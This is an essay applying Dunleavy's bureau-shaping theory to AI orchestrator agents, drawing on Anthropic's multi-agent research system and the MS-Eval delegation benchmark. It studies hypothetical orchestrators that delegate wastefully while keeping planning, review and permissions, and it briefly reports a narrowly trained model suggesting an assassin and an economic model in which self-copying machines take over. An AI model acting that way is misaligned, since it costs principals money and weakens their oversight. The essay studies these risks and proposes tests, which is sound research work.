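# Would AI Managers Delegate the Work and Keep Control? Bureau-Shaping and Orchestrator Agents

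## The bureau-shaping model and how orchestrator agents work

Bureau-shaping is a theory of how senior public officials behave. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy set it out in a 1985 article, *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, and a 1991 book, *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice*. He argued that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about how much money they administer. Given the chance, they will reshape their agency around policy and coordination, and push routine work out to other bodies and contractors.

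An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Its position resembles a senior official's because it plans, assigns and reviews work. Would it also delegate the work and keep control, as senior officials do in Dunleavy's theory? If so, how would that affect human oversight and the record of where money and computing resources went? The answers depend on how both the theory and the software work.

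### From bigger budgets to better work

Dunleavy was replying to the American economist William Niskanen. *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger, 1995) summarizes Niskanen's model, in which an agency supplies its services to a single sponsor, usually the government, in return for a lump-sum budget. The official in charge pushes for the largest budget the sponsor will accept, because salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all rise with it.

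Dunleavy kept much of this. His officials are also self-interested, and the sponsor still depends on the agency for most of what it knows about costs. But he dropped the all-powerful chief. In his account, an agency's policy emerges from the separate decisions of many officials, with senior officials having more influence, and it may be a policy that none of them wanted. A bigger budget is therefore a collective good, which many people must work for and everyone enjoys whether or not they worked for it.

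Alter-Shaw (2001), in *Shaping the Bureau or Maximising the Budget?*, a doctoral thesis on administrative reform in New Zealand, sets out the sum that each official has to do. Dunleavy adapted it from Anthony Downs's account of why people bother to vote. An official will campaign for a bigger budget only if

p × B − C > A

where B is what the official would gain from the increase, p is the chance that the increase depends on this one person's advocacy, C is the cost of advocating it, and A is what the same effort would bring if the official spent it on something else. The chance p shrinks only the benefit. The official pays the cost in full, win or lose.

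Some invented numbers show why rank matters. A clerk would gain 10 units from a bigger budget, has a one in a thousand chance of tipping the decision, and would use 0.05 units of effort campaigning for it. The clerk's expected return is 0.01 − 0.05, a small loss. A department head might gain 3 units, have a 0.4 chance of tipping the decision, and use 2 units of effort. The head's expected return is 1.2 − 2, a larger loss. The clerk would benefit from general pay rises, better conditions and new posts to be promoted into, but has almost no influence over the decision. The head has more influence, but would have to write the special papers, sit through the difficult meetings, court allies and defend the case in public, all for a gain that spreads through the whole organization. Neither has much reason to campaign. Other numbers would give another answer, and Dunleavy accepted that officials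 do sometimes seek more money, up to a point.

Past that point, he thought, the character of the work counts for more, and its importance grows with each promotion. In his model, senior officials like innovative work with long time horizons, wide discretion and little public exposure. They want to do it in small units, among able and congenial colleagues, close to the centre of political power. They dislike routine, short deadlines, large workforces, long hierarchies, quarrels and provincial postings. The list is plausible, but Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) object in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* that he never justified it.

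Growth can even make the work worse. Dunleavy gives the example of British public housing in a note to the 1985 article. At the peak of the building boom in 1966–67, local authorities' own architects designed only half of the dwellings, while private architects and contractors' architects designed the rest. In Birmingham, the council's architects did little in the late 1960s except draft and supervise contracts. By 1973 the national programme had shrunk by half, and local authority architects were designing three-quarters of the dwellings. These architects found design more rewarding than supervision, so a crude version of the theory, in which they would hand down the design work and keep the supervision, gets this case wrong.

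If senior officials cannot get better work by changing jobs, they can try to change the agency. Alter-Shaw lists five ways of doing it, following the 1991 book:

1. Reorganize the agency internally, so that policy and research get the resources and routine tasks sit in enclaves that need little attention from the top.
2. Change working practices, moving effort out of routine processing and into policy analysis and more sophisticated management systems.
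3. Redefine relations with outside partners, by writing down in contracts what each must deliver and by depending on them less, so that a partner's failure does less damage.
4. Compete with other bureaus for attractive functions, meaning those that bring prestige, influence and a high proportion of policy-level posts.
5. Export the unattractive functions, by load-shedding, hiving off and contracting out.

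Hiving off means moving a function out of an agency into a separate body that runs it. Contracting out leaves the agency responsible for the function but pays someone else to perform it. Dunleavy thought the export of functions by far the most radical of the five, and it explains something that Niskanen's model cannot easily explain, which is why senior officials so often go along with cuts. Marsh and colleagues spell this out for Britain's Next Steps agencies, created from 1988 to take executive work out of the main government departments. If Dunleavy is right, the officials at the top could live with a smaller budget because the work that went with the money was work they did not want. (Their own interviews with civil servants made them doubt it.)

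Shaw, who also wrote the New Zealand thesis, points out in a later article, *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under* (2004), that junior staff, by contrast, have reason to resist hiving off because it threatens their jobs and promotion prospects.

### Three meanings of "budget"

The argument so far has treated an agency's budget as one sum of money. Dunleavy complained that Downs and Niskanen did the same, and slid from one meaning of the word to another without noticing. He separated them:

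- The core budget is what an agency spends on its own operations, such as salaries, premises and equipment.
- The bureau budget is the core budget plus payments to private parties, including contractors and people who receive benefits.
- The programme budget is the bureau budget plus the money that the agency passes to other public bodies to spend.

(He also had a "super-programme" budget, which adds what other bodies spend from their own resources under the agency's guidance.)

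A hypothetical housing department spends £10 million on its own staff and offices, pays £30 million to private builders and tenants, and passes £60 million to local councils. Its core budget is £10 million, its bureau budget is £40 million and its programme budget is £100 million. The core budget includes £6 million for an in-house repairs service that the senior officials would rather not run. If they give it up, the effect on the three budgets depends on who takes over the repairs.

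| What the department does with repairs | Core (£m) | Bureau (£m) | Programme (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them in-house | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Contracts them out to a private firm | 4 | 40 | 100 |
| Hives them off to a public body that it funds | 4 | 34 | 100 |
| Hands them, with their money, to another department | 4 | 34 | 94 |

In all three transfers, the department's own operations shrink by the same £6 million. Judged by its core budget alone, the department looks much smaller each time, but in two of the three cases it still controls all the money it controlled before.

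The distinction also gives another reason why senior officials want bigger budgets less than Niskanen supposed. Dollery and Hamburger explain that officials gain personally from growth mostly through the core and bureau budgets, which pay for salaries and perks, while the trouble comes mostly from the programme budget, which the government and the public watch most closely. Officials should therefore seek bigger budgets most often where the core budget makes up most of the programme budget, as in an agency that delivers services with its own staff, and less often in an agency that mainly awards contracts or funds other bodies.

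It is less settled how large a core budget senior officials want. Alter-Shaw reports that the political scientist Oliver James thinks they prefer a small one, because managing a large staff leaves less time for policy. Alter-Shaw replies that in a small policy agency the core budget pays for good analysts and their training, so a core budget that is small in absolute terms but a large share of the total may suit them best.

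New Zealand's Department of Social Welfare came close to that pattern. In 1992 it moved its delivery work into self-contained business units, which is internal reorganization in Dunleavy's sense. In 1998 the unit that paid out benefits moved to a new department with nearly half the staff, and a year later child protection left as well. By Shaw's figures, the department had 5,980 employees in June 1997, and the policy ministry that remained in late 1999 had fewer than 200. The benefit payments, nearly 95 per cent of the bureau budget, also moved out, and the core budget then made up almost all of what was left. This was a transfer of the kind in the last row of the table. Senior officials had pressed for the separation, but ministers made the decisions.

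### One task through an orchestrator

The AI company Anthropic runs a system of this kind for research questions. A lead agent coordinates specialized subagents, which search in parallel. A subagent is an AI agent that an orchestrator starts for one part of a task. The programmer Simon Willison endorses Anthropic's definition of an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. For example, the model requests a search, reads the result, and makes further requests until it has finished.

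Suppose a town council wants to know which of five neighbouring towns have contracted out their refuse collection, and what each pays. The council is the principal, the person or organization the orchestrator acts for. A council employee types in the request.

The language model receives that request as tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one, and usage is usually billed by the token. Everything the model can consider at one time must fit in its context window. In the system that Anthropic described in June 2025, the window held 200,000 tokens, and any text beyond that limit was dropped.

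On its own, a language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, permissions and limits. When the model writes a request for a web search, the harness runs the search and puts the result into the context window. The harness also starts subagents at the model's request, if the developers have allowed this, and can cap the number of subagents or the tokens they use.

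According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, the lead agent first plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory outside the context window, so that the plan survives if the window overflows. Then it divides the question. For the council, the obvious division would be one part per town. The lead agent usually uses three to five subagents, according to theaiengineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, though the design permits any number.

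The orchestrator gives each subagent a written brief. A good brief for this task would include the town's name, a definition of contracting out, suggested places to look, and the form the answer should take. It has to be fairly complete, because the subagent works in its own context window and does not see the orchestrator's. The subagent has to guess anything the brief leaves out or do without it. If the orchestrator asks for the total value of the contract in one brief and the cost per household in another, the council will get figures it cannot compare, even if both subagents do exactly what they were asked.

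The subagents now search, judge what they find, and search again. Most of what they read never reaches the orchestrator. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party digest of the company's guidance, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If each subagent uses 40,000 tokens on its town and returns 1,500, the five together use 200,000, enough to fill the orchestrator's whole window, and the orchestrator receives 7,500, or less than 4 per cent. The arrangement is designed to compress the material in this way, but if a subagent reads that one town's contract lapsed last year and leaves this out of its summary, the orchestrator will not know unless it checks.

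The lead agent then compares the summaries. Because the process runs in rounds, the lead agent can start another subagent if one town is missing. When it has enough information, it writes the answer, and a separate step adds the citations. The council staff member then reads about a page of text.

Anthropic had practical reasons for building the system this way. It did 90.2 per cent better on the company's own research evaluation than a single agent running Claude Opus 4, a model Anthropic has since replaced, theaiengineer reports. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from dividing the labour rather than from using more tokens. Anthropic recommends the design for work that splits into many parallel parts, exceeds a single context window, or needs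 many complex tools. It advises against the design where all the agents need the same context or their parts depend heavily on one another, and it considered most coding closer to this second kind of work.

### Who divides the work

In this system, the lead agent does the planning, briefing, judging and final writing, and the subagents do the searching. This resembles the division of work Dunleavy describes, though neither Dunleavy nor Anthropic makes the comparison. It is an inference, and the resemblance alone is weak support for it, because Anthropic's engineers divided the work between lead agent and subagents before any request arrived. A limited context window is also a good reason to hand out the reading, whatever a model might be disposed to do.

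Within that line, the lead agent still makes choices, such as how many subagents to start and what to give them, and it can choose badly. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries, according to a passage of Anthropic's account that Willison quotes. The engineers dealt with such errors mainly by rewriting the prompts, the standing instructions that each agent receives. So the division of a task can reflect the principal's request, the developers' prompts and harness, the model's training, or a tendency of the model's own that nobody intended. Bureau-shaping in Dunleavy's sense would need the last of these, or training that amounts to the same thing. For any orchestrator, then, the question is who decides the division of labour and which functions stay at the top.

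## Whether the theory carries over to AI managers

No one appears to have published an application of bureau-shaping to AI agents, though there is related work. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* takes a catalogue of failures from 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems and sorts them almost perfectly into the problems that every organization has to solve. That is a good reason to borrow from organization theory, but it doesn't show that the agent in charge has the preferences that bureau-shaping attributes to British civil servants. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) applies Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, with its strict division of responsibilities and formal approvals, to the public bodies that have to govern AI agents, not to the agents themselves.

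Applying Dunleavy's model to orchestrators is therefore an inference, and it depends on how far the model's premises hold for them. In his model, a senior official has some freedom to change the agency's structure, prefers some kinds of work to others, has more influence than subordinates, and answers to a sponsor who cannot easily check on the official.

### The four premises

How much freedom an AI manager has over its team's structure depends on the software. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026), a critique of AI teams modelled on human ones, describes frameworks whose designers assign the roles of product manager, developer and tester to separate agents. The agent at the top of such a team cannot choose its structure. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system has more freedom, since it decides how many subagents to start and what to ask of them. *From Skills to Talent* (2026)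 proposes an "AI organisation" in which a talent market supplies verified agents on demand, so the team's membership can change with the work. An agent that recruited from this market would have about as much freedom as a department head, and perhaps more.

A preference for some kinds of work is much harder to establish. Economists have begun to ask whether their models of people fit AI agents, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) give reasons on both sides in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Developers build AI systems to achieve an objective with the actions and information available, which is roughly how economists describe a rational person. Some experiments have also found that language models choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, ranking outcomes and weighing them by their probability. But other researchers doubt that these preferences are stable, or that developers can reliably steer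 them. In an earlier version of the chapter, Hadfield and Koh add that few studies have examined whether AI agents hold stable beliefs.

Even if the rational model fits, self-interest doesn't follow from it. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), a study of agents that organize themselves, gives this objective for a whole group, with E for the expected value and the sum running over a series of tasks:

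J = E[ Σ (a₁Q + a₂M − a₃T − a₄C − a₅R) ]

Q is the quality of the solution, M its relevance to the mission, T the time taken, C the cost in tokens and R the risk, which covers errors and compliance failures. The a's are positive weights. Agents that maximized J exactly would be perfectly rational and indifferent to who did which part of the work. To turn one of them into a bureau-shaper, we would have to add a term of its own, say − a₆W, where W is the amount of disliked work that it does itself. (The extra term is an illustration and does not come from the study.)

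Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an AI agent's reward so that the agent has no reason to shirk. This is a serious objection to assuming that AI agents are self-interested, but it doesn't address Dunleavy's theory, in which officials want different work rather than less of it. A reward that penalizes idleness would not change that preference.

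Developers also cannot specify a reward completely. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an employment contract, which can never cover every circumstance, and conclude that we cannot be sure what AI agents are optimizing. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then suggested hiring an assassin to a user who was having trouble with a spouse. The model had not done this before the training. If narrow training can have a side effect like that, it could presumably also produce a leaning towards supervision. Experiments on which tasks models choose could test whether it has.

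It is also unclear which work an orchestrator would prefer. Much of Dunleavy's list has no obvious counterpart in software, because an orchestrator has no provincial posting to avoid, no congenial colleagues to seek out and no career. Orchestrators also don't choose their jobs, as human officials do. In *What Do Bureaucrats Like Doing?*, Gains and John (2010) surveyed English local government officials and found that people with different interests sort themselves into different types of job, which helps explain why people who enjoy coordination might end up coordinating.

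Influence does rise with rank in these systems, often more steeply than in a ministry, because subagents see little beyond the briefs the orchestrator writes. Influence over substance may not rise with rank, since a subagent that reads the documents decides what goes into the summary. The orchestrator's influence counts against bureau-shaping as much as for it, because Dunleavy's case against budget-maximizing relied on each official having only a small chance of tipping the decision. A lone orchestrator has no colleagues, so its chance is close to one. It looks more like Niskanen's all-powerful chief, and on this premise alone we would expect it to run up the largest token bill the principal will tolerate.

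In the earlier version, Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model of runaway growth among machines. Machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves, and some copy themselves too readily. If nobody can reliably tell these from the sound ones, they take over, and human consumption falls to zero. This result doesn't depend on machines preferring one kind of work to another. So for AI, the case for bureau-shaping over plain growth depends almost entirely on the premise that AI managers have such preferences. The two theories also predict different behaviour. A budget-maximizer would willingly use the extra tokens itself, while a bureau-shaper would delegate work it disliked even if the total bill fell.

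The last premise, that the sponsor cannot easily check, holds only in part. The council in the refuse example reads one page and never sees the searches behind it. But the harness can log every request and payment, which no minister could do with a department. The council could also run the same question again with subagents switched off and compare the bills, whereas nobody could run New Zealand's reforms twice. How much the principal knows therefore depends partly on which records it chooses to keep and read, although even a complete log would not show why an orchestrator delegated.

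### Staff or a separate body

Hiving off needs a separate body to receive the work, and a subagent may not be one. To count Australia's federal bureaus, Dollery and Hamburger had to decide what counted as a separate body. They looked for its own legislation, its own line in the appropriation bill, its own programme number, a title such as "department" or "office", and a head with direct access to the minister. Most subagents have nothing equivalent. They spend from the orchestrator's allowance, report only to the orchestrator and usually end when the task does.

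That makes it staff, though very temporary. A note in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* makes the same distinction between contracting in, where an agency directly employs extra staff, and contracting out. Dunleavy's budget categories roughly indicate where the AI cases belong, though the matches are an inference.

| Who does the work | How the money moves | Nearest equivalent in Dunleavy's scheme |
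|---|---|---|
| A subagent started for one task | The orchestrator spends it on its own operations | Staff, in the core budget |
| An outside person, firm or AI service | The orchestrator pays a contractor | Contracting out, in the bureau budget |
| A separate AI team under the same principal, with its own funds | The orchestrator passes money to the team, which decides how to spend it | Hiving off, in the programme budget |

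If an orchestrator moves 100,000 tokens of reading from its own context window to a subagent's, the principal still pays for about 100,000 tokens of reading, plus the brief and the summary, so the core budget has, if anything, grown. If the orchestrator instead pays an outside service for the reading, its own operations shrink while it still controls the money, which is much closer to what Dunleavy had in mind.

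Using subagents may still fit the mildest of Dunleavy's strategies, internal reorganization, which can also make it easier to move the work outside the organization later. Shaw points out that New Zealand's Department of Social Welfare could shed its services quickly because its 1992 reorganization had already separated them. Similarly, an orchestrator that has already divided its routine work into separate tasks, each with a brief and an expected output, could easily hand those tasks to a contractor.

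Memory is another difference between government agencies and AI hierarchies. After the Next Steps reforms, the chief executives of some British agencies sat on departmental boards, and Marsh and colleagues suggest that agencies in the field may have built up more policy expertise than their parent departments. An agency that lasts can build up knowledge and use it to challenge its department. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* calls AI hierarchies a "phantom bureaucracy" because their members typically remember little. In its example, a specification for a fictitious feature passes down the hierarchy. The developer agent has no history from which to challenge the premise, so it builds the feature flawlessly, and the tester agent approves it.

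The analogy is therefore closest for outside contractors and for teams that persist, spend and recruit on their own. It is weakest for subagents that stop running once they deliver a summary, as those in Anthropic's research system do.

### What bureau-shaping would look like

For an orchestrator, the model gives a prediction in two parts:

1. It delegates execution to excess. Excess delegation means delegation that leaves the principal worse off than if the orchestrator had done the work itself.
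2. It keeps planning, allocation, review and permissions. Permissions here are decisions about which tools, files and money the other agents may use.

Dunleavy's model fits an orchestrator only if it delegates too much of the legwork and also keeps the planning and review for itself. Neither behavior is enough on its own, because an orchestrator that starts too many subagents may be bad at judging the size of a job, and one that keeps the planning may be following its design. An orchestrator that hands over planning and review as readily as the legwork is shirking, which is not what the model describes.

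The first part is hard to test, as an invented example shows. A job costs $2 if the orchestrator does it directly and $3 if it delegates, with the same chance of success. An efficient orchestrator does the job itself. One that gains more than $1 worth from avoiding the work delegates, and the principal loses a dollar. ("Gains" describes a pattern of choices and doesn't imply a feeling.) If the cost of delegating falls to $1.50, both orchestrators delegate, the efficient one because it saves 50 cents, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour.

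In general, if c is the cost of doing the work directly, d the cost of delegating it and v the value to the orchestrator of avoiding it, the orchestrator delegates when

v > d − c

An efficient orchestrator has a v of zero, so it delegates only when d is below c. A bureau-shaping one behaves differently only where delegation loses money. A long record of profitable delegation therefore can't show whether an orchestrator is bureau-shaping, no matter how little of the work it did itself.

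The size of the loss also matters. An orchestrator with a v of 60 cents would decline to delegate at $3 and pass the test. If the tester raised the price from $2 in ten-cent steps, the same orchestrator would still delegate at $2.50, and the tester could estimate v from the price at which it stopped.

The second part of the prediction, that the orchestrator keeps the planning, needs a test in which delegating is cheaper. Suppose planning a job costs $2 if the orchestrator does it and $1.50 if another agent does it equally well. An efficient orchestrator would delegate the planning, while a bureau-shaper would keep it and waste 50 cents. Its v would therefore be positive for execution and negative for planning, and either can cost the principal money.

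The orchestrator in such a test has to know the prices, because if it believes the $3 job will cost $1.80, it is mistaken rather than self-interested. Planning and execution also may not separate cleanly. One senior official told Marsh and colleagues that he totally disagreed with the distinction between management and policy, because a permanent secretary's hardest management task was managing the making of policy. Similarly, writing a good brief may take a fair amount of reading, and review can mean redoing part of the job. The tester therefore has to decide, before seeing the results, which steps count as planning, because otherwise almost any division of labour will fit the theory.

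### Other causes of the same structure

Shaw objects that Dunleavy's model does not account for officials who reorganize for reasons other than bureau-shaping. They may want better performance, or may hand over a service because their own department lacks the expertise to run it. The resulting structure can look the same as successful bureau-shaping. At least six such alternative explanations apply to orchestrators.

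Limited context windows, cheaper models and parallel speed all make delegation worth paying for. An orchestrator is probably less likely to succeed alone if its material doesn't fit in its context window. If a smaller model costs a fifth as much per token, it can use four times as many tokens and still cost less. If five searches take ten minutes each, five subagents can finish them in about ten minutes instead of fifty. In the $3 case, the council has lost nothing if it would pay more than a dollar to get its answer 40 minutes sooner.

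These causes disappear from a properly constructed losing case, because the tester has already counted them. What remains is harder to rule out.

Training rewards could lead an orchestrator to delegate even when the cost outweighs the benefit. If developers reward accurate answers and ignore the cost of producing them, a model may learn to start subagents for every job, however small. It would do this without any preference about the kind of work. One way to tell it from a bureau-shaper is that it should delegate planning as readily as searching wherever that helps accuracy.

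Instructions can have the same effect. A developer who writes "use subagents for research" with large projects in mind will get subagents on small ones too. A tester can check for this easily by deleting or reversing the instruction and running the job again. If the extra delegation stops, the orchestrator was following the instruction.

Designers may copy human organizations, as they plainly do in frameworks with product managers and testers. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* cites a finding from sociology that bureaucracies often mimic similar organizations without asking whether the structure suits them, and software developers may well do the same. They can have a decent reason, since even *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, which is critical of the practice, accepts that familiar roles help people understand an AI system and hold someone accountable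 for it. But the structure may make the system perform worse. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* reports that self-organizing agents outperformed designed structures, though a language model scored the quality. If that result holds up, efficiency cannot fully explain why designers build hierarchies.

The model itself may also imitate human managers. Hadfield and Koh note that language models learn from economics textbooks and accounts of human economic behaviour, and that they may share some human biases. Their training text presumably includes many examples of managers handing out work and reviewing it, so an orchestrator called a "manager" in its prompt might delegate because human managers do. A tester could give the same agent the same job at the same prices, calling it a manager in half the runs and a researcher in the other half. If it delegates more when called a manager, imitation is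 the more likely cause.

The principal loses a dollar whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting a prompt takes minutes, while retraining a model takes far longer. A preference that persisted when the prompt and label changed would also be more likely to appear in untested settings.

### How the theory fared with human officials

Dunleavy's model has a mixed record even with the senior officials it was meant to describe. Marsh and colleagues drew on interviews with 77 senior British officials, 51 of them retired, from four departments. Under the model, the creation of the Next Steps agencies should have left senior officials with less management and more policy work. None of the interviewees thought permanent secretaries, the officials who head departments, had gained a larger policy role, and over 80 per cent thought their management role had grown. One permanent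 secretary had spent about half his time on policy before the reforms and less than 30 per cent after them, and he welcomed the change. Much of the policy work had moved to officials several grades below.

The interviewees also agreed that they had not started the reforms. Peter Kemp, the official who ran the programme, had Margaret Thatcher's backing, and departments went ahead when their ministers wanted to. This is a stronger objection to the model than the dispute over officials' preferences, because officials who don't decide the structure cannot be shaping it, whatever they prefer.

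The sample was not representative, and people's accounts of their own motives are unreliable. Marsh and colleagues think interviews are worth having, but they quote a critic who, borrowing a joke from Milton Friedman, said that asking businessmen to explain their decisions is about as useful as asking octogenarians to explain their long lives. An orchestrator's account of why it delegated deserves at least as much suspicion, which is a reason to prefer tests with known prices. Keith Dowding and Oliver James also disputed the critique, and Marsh, Richards and Smith welcomed some of their criticisms in *Understanding and Explaining Civil Service Reform*.

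Australian figures support the same conclusion as the British interviews. Dollery and Hamburger compared the federal bureaus of 1982–83 with those of 1991–92. Of the 67 bureaus created in between, only 15 clearly fitted the pattern of policy work splitting from delivery. Another 23 had wholly or largely new functions, 17 came from commercializing internal services, and 12 came from other rearrangements. Staff numbers grew mainly in bodies that regulated, taxed or paid benefits, as one might expect under a Labor government. But officials did not effectively resist commercialization, as Dunleavy had predicted.

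In New Zealand, one department fitted the model and another did not. Shaw found that Social Welfare pressed to give up its services, while the Department of Labour fought to keep its employment service. Labour's leaders thought that policy advice would suffer without information from the people doing the work. The department lost the service, and with it 1,294 of its 2,196 staff. An orchestrator could have the same reason to do some of the reading itself, since a summary leaves things out.

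Some evidence supports Dunleavy's model. James concluded that the desire for more policy time was a key factor in Next Steps. Shaw also cites a study of Australian local authorities in which senior managers used competitive tendering to shed manual workers and take on more supervisors and professionals. That is probably the nearest human parallel to an orchestrator that contracts out its legwork. Gains and John's survey broadly supports the model too, but finds more variety in what officials want. Dunleavy himself now argues, in *The bureaucracy as an interest group* (2019), that different agency structures give top officials different motives, so that some oversupply while others create queues or cut too far. If AI is similar, the same model might behave differently in two harnesses.

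Designers seem to have the same role over AI managers that politicians have over officials, but with more power. They write the harness, cap the number of subagents and decide which model sits at the top. In April 2001 New Zealand's new government announced that it would merge the policy ministry with the department that paid benefits, apparently without consulting officials, undoing much of the earlier reform. A designer can make a change that large by editing a configuration file. A designer can also try to retrain an orchestrator that delegates too much, whereas ministers mostly had to accept the preferences their officials already had. When designers fix the structure and the orchestrator only fills it in, the designers are responsible for any excess delegation.

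But politicians also take advice. Social Welfare's officials advised ministers to extend a new work scheme to all working-age beneficiaries. Ministers agreed, which raised the number of people the scheme covered from 82,672 to 354,234 and strengthened the case for the merger the officials wanted. If the preference premise is true, a designer who asks an orchestrator how many agents a job needs, or lets it propose its own team and budget, is also taking advice from an interested party. The designer would still make the final decision, as the ministers did.

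## Controlled tests of task preference and delegation

The simplest way to find out whether a model would rather manage than do the work is to offer it both and see which it chooses. Anthropic used similar choice experiments for the welfare assessment in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, giving the model pairs of tasks and recording which one it chose. Opus 4 avoided tasks that could contribute to harm and favoured creative, helpful and philosophical ones. This is some evidence that a model can have consistent preferences about work. But those preferences concerned the subject of a task and its consequences, while an official in Dunleavy's model cares about which part of the same job they do.

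No published experiment appears to offer a model a choice between routine execution and coordination, but one would not be hard to design. It could use the earlier example of the five refuse contracts. In one option, the model reads all five and reports the prices. In the other, it writes briefs for five agents, who read one contract each, and combines their results. Both options use the same documents and produce the same answer, so if the model consistently chose the second, the subject matter could not explain it. The tester would have to make the options about equally long and difficult, since otherwise the model might be choosing the easier one. Even then, a choice between two descriptions may not predict what a model does halfway through a real job.

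Delegation benchmarks, which compare models on fixed sets of jobs, are closer to real work. They record what an orchestrator did when it could use subagents, though most give it little choice about whether to use them.

### MS-Eval: 166 jobs and a free choice

The exception is *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which the main agent decides whether to delegate. It has 166 office-type tasks in eight areas, including course management, online shops, railways and academic research. Each model did every task twice, once working alone and once with the same tools plus two more for starting subagents.

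The researchers wrote a plan for each task, specifying when to start subagents, which type to use, and which parts of the task to give them. They judged that 89 tasks needed subagents and that the main agent could do the other 77 efficiently enough alone. In one of the 89, a PhD student wants a spreadsheet and a slide deck on five recent papers about language models. The plan uses nine subagents in three rounds. Two look over a methodology guide and the available papers, five then read one paper each, and finally one writes the spreadsheet while another writes the slides.

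Two rates describe how often a model departed from these judgements. Let D_need be the set of 89 tasks, D_no-need the set of 77, and D_del the tasks on which the model used at least one subagent for something other than planning. Then

over-delegation rate = |D_no-need ∩ D_del| / |D_no-need|

under-delegation rate = |D_need \ D_del| / |D_need|

The over-delegation rate is the share of tasks not needing subagents on which the model used them anyway. The under-delegation rate is the share of tasks needing subagents on which it used none. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over-delegated on 72 of the 77 tasks that did not need subagents (93.5 per cent) and under-delegated on 7 of the 89 that did. It therefore used subagents on 154 of the 166 tasks (72 + 82).

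The table gives both rates for all eight models, with the number of tasks in brackets. The last column shows how much each model's success rate over all 166 tasks changed when it could delegate, compared with working alone.

| Model | Over-delegation (of 77) | Under-delegation (of 89) | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% (72) | 7.8% (7) | −21.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% (50) | 8.9% (8) | +4.2 |
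| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.7% (46) | 15.7% (14) | +10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.1% (44) | 16.8% (15) | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 50.6% (39) | 26.9% (24) | +1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% (23) | 39.3% (35) | −4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% (13) | 50.5% (45) | +10.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% (7) | 79.7% (71) | +3.6 |

Over-delegation falls and under-delegation rises with each row down the table, and no model did well on both measures. The models differ mostly in how readily they delegate, and much less in how well they choose when to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol made little distinction between tasks, and used subagents on 92 per cent of those that needed them and on a slightly higher share of those that didn't. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used them on 49 per cent of the tasks that needed them and 17 per cent of those that didn't.

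All eight models worked under the same kind of prompt with the same types of subagent, so the spread from 25 to 154 delegated tasks must come largely from differences between the models. This is the benchmark's best evidence that models differ in their tendency to delegate, but it doesn't show what that tendency consists of.

### What the delegation bought

Averaged over all the tasks, delegation cost more for every model except Kimi K3, which saved about $0.40 a task. The extra cost ranged from about $0.10 a task for GLM-5.3-Flash to $4.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

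Ding and colleagues also compare costs on the tasks where a model both delegated and succeeded. They use a score that can be turned into a ratio. If S is the average cost of working alone and M the cost with subagents, the score is

U = S / (M + S)

so 50 per cent means equal cost and anything lower means that delegation cost more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.4 per cent, which works out at M/S = 0.726/0.274, or about 2.6 times the cost of working alone. Claude Sonnet 5 paid about 1.9 times as much, and Kimi K3 very slightly less than it would have paid alone.

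The value of the extra spending varied a great deal between models. Qwen3.8-Max used subagents on 46 tasks that supposedly didn't need them, but it still solved 17 more tasks overall than it had alone. At about $1 extra per task, each additional success cost roughly $10, which many principals would be happy to pay. GPT-5.6 Sol cost more and did worse. It failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone and solved 9 that it had failed alone, a net loss of 36. A principal who left this model free to delegate would have been worse off over the whole set, so its behaviour is the clearest case here of excess delegation. Its 93.5 per cent over-delegation rate would not have been enough to show this, since Qwen's rate was also high and its results improved.

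In the case study, the researchers attributed 33 of the 45 lost tasks to errors that spread from one agent to the next. One task was to analyze teaching assistants' workloads. A data-analyst subagent took only a few steps and returned an incomplete summary, which the subagents writing the spreadsheet and the emails relied on. The team got the task wrong after 41 steps, although the same model working alone had got it right in 21.

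(Steps here are "critical steps". The main agent's steps all count, but when several subagents run at once only the slowest one's steps do, so the figure roughly tracks waiting time.)

Another task required course enrolment data in a spreadsheet, a slide deck and an online sheet. GLM-5.3 ran its subagents in parallel and needed 23 steps, compared with 36 when it worked alone. GPT-5.6 Sol ran four subagents one after another and needed 63 steps, compared with 25 alone. On a literature review, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly sent five subagents to read papers on five topics, but then sent a sixth to write the document, which the main agent could have done itself. The sixth subagent used 70 steps, while a single agent had completed the whole review in 51.

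Across all eight models, the researchers compared 1,328 pairs of runs and found that the version with subagents available had some advantage in 625 and none in 703. In 305 of the 625, the main agent used no subagents and found a better way to do the task alone than the single agent had. These gains can't be credited to delegation, which makes the last column of the table harder to interpret. The most extreme case was MiniMax-M3, which used no subagents in 24 of the 26 tasks that it completed with subagents available but failed as a single agent.

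### The same model with different subagents

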